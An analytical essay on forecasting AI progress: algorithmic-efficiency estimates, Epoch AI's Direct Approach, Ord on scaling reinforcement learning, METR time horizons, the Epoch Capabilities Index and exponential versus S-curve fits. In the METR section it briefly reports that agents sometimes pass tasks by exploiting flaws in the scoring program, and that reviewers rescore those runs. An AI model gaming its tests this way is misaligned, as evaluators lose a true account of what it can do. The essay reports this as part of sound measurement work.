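The weak point is k, because a small change in k greatly changes the exponential. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 models alone give a factor of 20, and allowing for statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. On the central estimate, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that would remain if compute stopped growing.

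*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest figure. For each of several scores on a composite index, the post fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a weighted average is 57-fold. The post's overall guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

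Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Removing both models gave 44-fold and 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other objection, which still stands, is that the slopes in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* range from twofold a year at one score to about 30,000-fold at another, which suggests an unreliable method. Newer models may also have been trained more directly for these benchmarks, and many use extra compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Shah still agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress, and his own forecast implied about 13-fold over the next year.

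| Estimate | What it compares | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Prediction error after pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability of frontier models | about 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest model to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, or how quickly others can reproduce an ability with less compute. Those who follow know the ability is possible, and they can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. The first team to reach an ability has neither advantage, so it would be a mistake to multiply fivefold growth in compute by a 60-fold catch-up rate and project 300-fold growth in effective compute at the frontier.

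The word "algorithmic" may also be misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the savings may come from better data, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to calling all progress that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic". Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of data and models by comparing model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and datasets from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, to the far larger and better filtered UltraFineWeb. They found that most of the progress came from data, but they call the conclusion that work on models mattered much less a "naive interpretation".

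### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying compute by efficiency also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations each saved less than half of the compute. Their savings also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold saving over older networks, compared with the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

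The large gains appeared only when the researchers compared whole architectures at increasing scale. Before transformers, language models were usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, but to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. The two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. When that happens, the saving grows with compute as

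saving ∝ C^(1 − b_old / b_new)

For example, if the old exponent is 0.08 and the new one is 0.10, the saving grows as C^0.2. A developer who uses 100,000 times as much compute then gets ten times the saving from the same invention.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of notable models in 2023. They attribute a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency to the transformer, 3.7-fold to the switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, and 2.6-fold to everything else they counted, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that total depends on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* also distinguishes gains that depend on scale from those that don't, and estimates the transformer's advantage at 10- to 50-fold at large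 scale.

Awkwardly, the measured rate of progress therefore depends on which old model serves as the reference. For example, a developer might train the same mixture-of-experts transformer design every year with more compute, without inventing anything. This design sends each token through only part of the network. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the measured growth against that reference is zero.

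This weakens the "only efficiency grows" column above. Part of the threefold improvement came from using existing inventions at larger scale, and that part would stop when compute stopped growing. Researchers might also miss new inventions whose advantage appears only in large runs. The Rosetta Stone estimate has the same problem because it holds k fixed as algorithms improve, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the data to test that assumption.

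It is hard to say how much would be left. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated by several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the 352 considerably. Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000, perhaps because they ran no experiments on data. They found that improvements to transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent. Ord's complaint that algorithmic progress only lowers the constant in front of the law therefore seems right for those improvements, though not for the transformer itself.

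### The Direct Approach

A scaling law gives the loss that a budget will buy, but not how low the loss has to be. In 2023, Epoch AI proposed a way to set the target, which it calls the Direct Approach:

1. The part of the loss above the floor measures how much the model's predictions differ from real human text, per token.
2. Each token therefore gives a judge a little evidence about whether a person or a model wrote the text. If the gap halves, the judge needs twice as many tokens to decide.
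3. People are worse at this than an ideal statistical judge. Epoch AI assumes that they need about 53 times as many tokens, and calls this the slowdown factor.
4. The target is a model whose text passes as a human expert's for the length of a scientific paper, typically about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI could transform the economy by automating research.
5. The Chinchilla law then gives the compute at which the gap becomes small enough.

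Epoch AI calls the answer a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to automate reasoning that need less compute than imitating human writing this closely. It lowered its estimates to allow for that. The model combined these estimates with projections of spending, hardware and efficiency, and gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI said these figures were the outputs of an extrapolation and not its overall view.

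The method improves on biological anchors by using measurements of real models instead of the brain. But its compute estimate is extremely sensitive to the length of text, because the exponent is small. Passing for ten times as many tokens requires a gap one-tenth the size, which takes about 3 million times the compute with Chinchilla's exponents. Epoch AI's 80% range for the length, which came from an internal poll, is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. That range alone covers about 13 orders of magnitude of compute.

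The slowdown factor has a similar effect in the other direction. Setting it at 53 cuts the compute requirement by about 11 orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective of its parameters. It also undermines the claim to an upper bound, because a model could write papers that fool a human judge but contain errors a better judge would notice, and such a model may not be able to do the research. The law comes from internet text, and applying it to scientific writing at far lower losses than anyone has measured is another uncertain extrapolation.

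### Ord on reinforcement learning and inference

Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that reinforcement learning (RL) and inference compute (the compute spent on answering) both give poor returns.

He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a mathematics competition for strong school students. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 roughly fit the same pattern, in which ten times as much RL compute improves performance about as much as three times as much inference compute.

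Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier studies suggest that matching such a step with inference takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, and doubling the number of orders of magnitude gives a million times as much compute for RL.

Scaling up RL was nevertheless cheap at first, because developers started from almost nothing. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. A million-fold increase from there would take a million data centres like Grok 4's, which has 200,000 chips, and five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected perhaps another 10-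 or 100-fold increase in RL. After that, he expected gains to come mostly from longer reasoning, which customers pay for every time they use the model. *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand* gives an extreme case, in which a preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that Ord's ten-year-old can do in a couple of minutes.

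Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but disputes that RL scales poorly and that the added inference cost will last. It objects that Ord's slopes come from a handful of points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, which Ord partly answers with a later version of the o1 chart that has relative numbers. Its stronger objection is that a better RL algorithm can change the slope. In one comparison, run at much lower compute than frontier training, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as an older one. If that held at the frontier, returns to RL compute would match returns to inference compute, and Ord's 10,000-fold figure would shrink to about 100-fold.

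Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small distilled models behind some of these savings. The savings also apply to abilities that AI already has. Developers still pay full price for each new step at the frontier, so falling prices don't solve Ord's problem there.

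Later results don't clearly support either side. With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well on ARC-AGI-3 without reasoning as with it, so long reasoning can't account for all recent progress. But Ord had allowed for one or two more jumps from RL, and developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it.

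## Extrapolating measured capabilities

Forecasters can also ignore the inputs and extrapolate what AI systems achieve. An early version of this approach used researchers' estimates instead of test results. In 2012, Robin Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he had been asking AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the past 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10%, and most had noticed no acceleration. Hanson concluded that at that rate, human-level AI would take two to four centuries.

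The question's strength is that it asks experts about the past of a field they know well. But Hanson had only about a dozen answers, and his result depends on extending them in a straight line. If a field had covered 5% of the distance and its total progress instead doubled every five years, it would finish in about 22 years. The experts also had no unit for measuring the distance, so nobody can check whether 5% was right.

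Most forecasters today fit exponential curves to test results instead, and they usually get years, not centuries.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

The best-known curve of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The current procedure, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, works like this:

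1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of one hour and four hours, this is two hours.) Most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. If t is the human time for a task, then P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
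4. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon.
5. METR plots the logarithm of h for leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus describes one of the longer tasks, which involves a program that must process payments and avoid duplicate transactions across time zones and currencies. Human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

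A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies widely from one task to another. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

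On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. Those two values imply that β is about 0.8, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring it would take many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

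| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026 with more tasks than the previous version. GPT-5's measured time horizon rose 56% in the new version, from 137 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

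### Three doubling times, three dates

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. With Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole record, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Later fits on Dror Poleg's dashboard are similar, at about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

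A forecaster might ask when the horizon will reach a working month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. Starting from Opus 4.5, this takes

log₂(10,020 / 320) ≈ 5 doublings

| Doubling time | Models used | Horizon reaches 167 hours | Predicted horizon in early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | February 2027 | 9.4 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | September 2027 | 7.9 hours |
| 196 days | since 2019 | July 2028 | 6.9 hours |

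The choice of starting year alone moves the date by 17 months. METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is above all three predictions. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes all three. The result for Mythos Preview supports the fast rate more clearly. The three rates predicted about 14, 10 and 8 hours for the end of March, and METR estimated at least 16, though it considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

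On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 320 to 293 minutes, which delays the three projected dates by 11 to 25 days. As with the brain estimates, an error in the starting value has little effect on the dates, but any error in the doubling time is multiplied by five in this projection.

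METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

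### Few long tasks, and fewer timed ones

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remained that could set an upper limit on its horizon. Lee reports that METR's David Rein has insisted the measurement is extremely noisy.

The human completion times are least reliable for these same long tasks. Nobody has finished some of them under test conditions, so METR relies on experts' estimates. In the discussion under *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR says that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. The statistician recalls that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three (more than one and a half doublings) of the measured time.

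Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that the human testers are a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR says most attended one of the world's top 100 universities and that they average about five years of experience. But they were unfamiliar with the project. When METR asked contractors to repeat jobs its own staff had done in their normal work, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours.

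If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is overstated by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. The factor is probably smaller for longer tasks, though, because a newcomer to a month-long job has time to learn the context. Suppose an insider would need one minute for a task that takes a newcomer ten minutes, and half the time for a task that takes a newcomer 167 hours. The second task is then 5,000 times as long as the first in insiders' time, but only 1,000 times as long on METR's scale. Progress would be faster than METR's graph shows, but would have started from a much shorter horizon.

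METR must also decide which successes are genuine, because an agent can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Software and people look for such runs, and reviewers rescore them. A few of these decisions can matter a lot among the longest tasks in the collection. If β is 0.8 and a review lowers the success rate on a group of similar tasks from 60% to 40%, the horizon implied by that group falls by a factor of about 2.8.

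### Success half the time, and success at work

Many forecasters prefer the 80% horizon because a tool that fails half the time needs close supervision, but the 80% horizon is harder to estimate. The same reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. For example, among tasks of one length, a model might solve 80% of those of average difficulty, 97% of the easiest third and 30% of the hardest third. Its overall success rate would be only 69%, and it would need shorter tasks to reach 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR had given about 15.

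That correction may be far too large. A commenter from METR replied that METR's curve already includes easy and hard tasks at each length, and the reanalysis's author conceded that the original post had misdescribed METR's method. The statistician who works with METR got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's with a similar model. The difference probably comes from errors in the estimated human times, which make tasks of equal length look more varied than they are. The doubling time is less disputed. Assuming exponential growth, the reanalysis found a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), although other curve shapes fitted equally well.

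Data from actual work give another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete internal research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents completing 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to serve models.

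Fitting METR's curve through each month's two figures, with tasks placed in the middle of their range on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This calculation is rough, because two points determine each curve and the 80% values lie far outside the measured range, but it suggests why people can disagree about the same data. The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, while the 80% horizon hardly moved, because agents improved at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. Ramez Naam emphasises the 80% horizon in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that OpenAI's grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the gap is widening.

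The level is also lower, since two hours and 13 minutes is about a seventh of the 16 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview half a year earlier. Researchers may hand over harder jobs as their agents improve, which would hide some progress. Even so, METR's time horizons are not a direct measure of what AI can do in an ordinary research job, because METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

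### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Timing people is slow and expensive. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index needs only published benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is again an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer adjusts C, D and α together until the formula's predictions match 1,324 scores from 179 models as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models' scores link their tests.

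The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. The zero point is therefore a choice, and Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The frontier rises roughly linearly with release date, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The fit doesn't use dates or compute, so the method doesn't force this trend to be linear. Extending the line gives about 4.4 units by October 2028.

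Ho and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on past data. Using only models released before September 2024, they extended the line over the following year, and the forecast slightly underestimated actual progress. They chose that date because it fell just before reasoning models appeared, and every model that advanced the frontier afterward was a reasoning model. This made it a hard test, though a single test is limited evidence. A small error on this scale can also mean a large error in time horizon, since by their conversion a miss of 0.2 units makes the horizon wrong by a factor of two.

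They also searched for a break in the trend and found one in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they ran the same search on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the earlier trend of about 15. Progress may have accelerated more recently inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,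 so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

### "5000 times more capable"

The index climbs steadily while METR's horizon explodes, but the two charts show much the same trend. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect):

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year, which means it doubles roughly every four months. AI progress can therefore look linear or exponential depending on which quantity is plotted.

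This is a problem for a passing claim in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). The paper extends METR's 80% horizons with a doubling time of seven months and projects that AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030", or 200 times more capable than GPT-5. The arithmetic is correct, since a factor of 5,000 is just over 12 doublings, which take about seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

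The problem is the word "capable", because saying that one thing has twice as much of something as another requires a scale with a true zero. Length has a true zero, but temperature in Celsius doesn't, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Here are the same comparisons on three scales, with both versions of the index extended at their current rates to spring 2030.

| Scale | GPT-5 relative to GPT-4 | Frontier in 2030 relative to GPT-4 |
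|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | 25 times | 5,000 times |
| Index, original units | 1.7 times | 3.3 times |
| Index, rescaled | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |

The ratios in the two lower rows are meaningless because the zero points on their scales were chosen for convenience. The ratio in the top row is meaningful because hours have a true zero, but it compares task lengths rather than ability. A fluent speaker might take ten minutes to translate a letter that takes a beginner with a dictionary all day. People would say that the speaker knows the language far better, but few would say 50 times better.

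Treating hours as capability also implies that AI improved more in the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 than in its entire previous history, which hardly anyone would say. On METR's corrected figures, the horizon rose by 426 minutes in those ten weeks, compared with 293 minutes in all the years up to Opus 4.5.

Taking logarithms removes this oddity but doesn't produce an even scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may account for some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025. It can't explain the later growth, because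 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already 60 minutes, and the horizon still doubled about every 113 days from there to Opus 4.5.

The evidence for an acceleration in 2024 has a similar weakness. The acceleration shows up in both the index and the time horizon, but this may not be independent confirmation. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the time models got better at those skills, and METR's collection joins very short tasks to much longer ones of a different kind. If the newer or longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like a speed-up in both measures.

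Forecasts about particular tasks mostly escape the objection. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and 200 times that is 83 hours. O'Neill and colleagues' projection therefore implies that in 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time at self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person about two working weeks. That is less striking than "5000 times more capable", but someone could check it. They caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

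### How errors grow with distance

Even a trend in well-defined units becomes less reliable the further anyone extends it. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured how much less reliable, using cost records for more than 50 technologies, such as solar panels and computer memory. They made thousands of forecasts from past years, each by extending the trend of the preceding few years, and compared them with actual costs.

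In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. If K is the typical size of a shock, m is the number of past yearly changes in the record and τ is the number of years ahead, then

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and on its own it would make the error grow with the square root of the forecast distance. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and on its own it would make the error grow in direct proportion to the distance. A longer record reduces the second term, which dominates once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back. The real errors were larger than this version predicts because shocks in neighbouring years were correlated, so Farmer and Lafond adjusted their formula to allow for this.

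For illustration, suppose that METR's horizon typically grows by one doubling more or less than its average each year. The typical errors, in doublings, are then:

| Years ahead | Seven-year record | Two-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 7.7 |

The length of the record hardly matters for a one-year extrapolation, but over ten years the typical error is a factor of 30 with the long record and more than 200 with the short one. This makes it hard to choose between METR's doubling times of 196 and 89 days. The 196-day estimate uses more data but includes years when growth may have followed a different trend, while the 89-day estimate is more current but is based on about two years of models.

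The formula assumes that the underlying trend continues, and Farmer and Lafond could test it because solar panel prices can be compared across years. AI forecasters have no such record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The size of the shocks is therefore a guess too. If it is one doubling a year, extending a six-year record four and a half years ahead gives a typical error of 2.8 doublings, or a factor of seven. O'Neill and colleagues' 5,000 could then easily be 700 or 35,000, even if the trend never changed.

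## Telling exponential growth from an S-curve

Every extrapolation so far assumes that the trend will continue, but growth that uses up something finite eventually slows. An epidemic grows exponentially only until few people are left to infect. The standard formula for growth of this kind is the logistic curve, the most familiar S-curve:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. Growth speeds up until the inflection point, t₀, where h is half of K, and then slows.

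Long before t₀, the term e^(−r(t − t₀)) is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters. The curve is then almost identical to an ordinary exponential:

E(t) = K × e^(r(t − t₀))

Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point later by one doubling time leaves E unchanged. Early data therefore can't distinguish a low ceiling that is close from a high one that is far away. Dividing the S-curve by its matching exponential shows how slowly the two separate:

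h / E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − h/K

The S-curve falls below the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the gap is 10%. The growth rate falls by the same fraction, so an early doubling time of T becomes T / (1 − h/K). For an early doubling time of four months, this gives:

| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Current doubling time | Time until the inflection point |
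|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | none |

A 10% gap between the exponential and the S-curve is far too small to see in METR's time horizons, since the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even at the inflection point, the S-curve is only one doubling behind, which could look like a four-month delay between releases. The gap is even harder to see in practice because a forecaster has to fit the exponential to the same data, and the slowdown lowers the fitted growth rate.

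Test scores in percent are different because they have a known ceiling. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick for drawing exponential curves through such scores. His curve for GDPval, a test of professional work, stood at 87% in early March and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% in late April. The post is right that a logistic curve suits these scores better, but the scores aren't good evidence for its further claim that AI itself is slowing. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model's score on a test is an S-shaped function of its capability, so capability that rises in a straight line still produces a logistic curve on every test.

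### An inflection point in June 2025

METR's time horizon has no built-in maximum, so a ceiling there would mean more than one on a benchmark with a maximum score. METR's original paper considered an S-curve but put the inflection point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) disputed this. It fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

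The result depends on which errors the fit minimises. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting twice the true value counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the same percentage error counts more for models with longer horizons. Putting GPT-4's horizon at 7 minutes instead of 3.5 adds about 12 to the sum of squared errors, while an error of only 10% on GPT-5's 137 minutes (the figure from METR's older tasks) adds 188. Giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero would also add only about 12, but on a logarithmic scale that error would be infinite.

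A curve fitted to the horizons in raw minutes mostly follows the few newest models. Their horizons rose by roughly similar numbers of minutes, which resembles the nearly straight middle of an S-curve. Fitting the logarithms of the horizons seems better because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon, and a 14-minute error that is trivial for GPT-5 would be enormous for GPT-4.

Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They concede that the comparison isn't fair, because they fitted the S-curve to minimise this error and METR didn't fit its exponential that way. Their curve also has three adjustable parameters, while METR's has two, and they tested it only on the data they had fitted it to.

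Whether a curve has an inflection point depends on the scale. On a logarithmic chart, a logistic curve bends downwards from the start and has no inflection point. Similarly, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that phrases like "hitting the wall" presuppose an even scale that AI capability lacks. Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty over a range of task lengths, so steadily improving models could move quickly through that range and then appear to slow down.

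### The models that came next

The published errors limit how high the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' curve can be. An average squared error of 27 over 15 models gives a total squared error of about 411, so no model can be more than about 20 minutes (the square root of 411) from the curve, assuming the errors are in minutes, as their size suggests. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the curve was at 157 minutes or less by then, and lower at the inflection point. Since the ceiling is twice the value at the inflection point, it must be below about 315 minutes, or five and a quarter hours.

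Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 but not among the 15 models, had already reached about 290 minutes on the same tasks. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March. The Opus 4.6 estimate is more than twice the highest ceiling the curve allows, and the Mythos Preview estimate is more than three times that ceiling.

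Part of the difference comes from the new tasks that METR (2026) adopted in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 8 hours. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 includes 8 hours, but the estimate for Mythos Preview is still twice that.

Ge and colleagues had said they were trying to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The failure of their curve doesn't refute that. It is harder to reconcile that failure with the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, whose abstract still places the inflection point in the past.

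### Stacked S-curves

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting, because it offers a reason for growth to look exponential and then stop. It treats the horizon as the product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" covers what a model gains from size, data and ordinary training, and "reasoning" covers gains from training to think step by step. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fit put the inflection point for base ability on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, base ability was already flattening when reasoning became the main source of growth, and growth will end without another breakthrough of similar size.

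They support this with a theorem about k logistic curves multiplied together, each with a ceiling of 1 and with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is the logistic function and α, the spacing, is at least 2. Before the first inflection point, every factor grows like eˣ, so the product of k factors grows like e^(kx). When one factor flattens, it stops adding to the growth, but the others keep growing. The product levels off only after the last inflection point, when it is between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

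Ge and colleagues conclude that progress "continues exponentially until the final inflection point". The theorem supports this only loosely, since the growth rate drops each time a factor flattens. If three S-curves would each double the total every 12 months alone, together they double it every four months. After the first flattens, the doubling time is six months, and after the second it is 12. With ten such curves, the first flattening would lengthen the doubling time by only 11%, which would be easy to miss.

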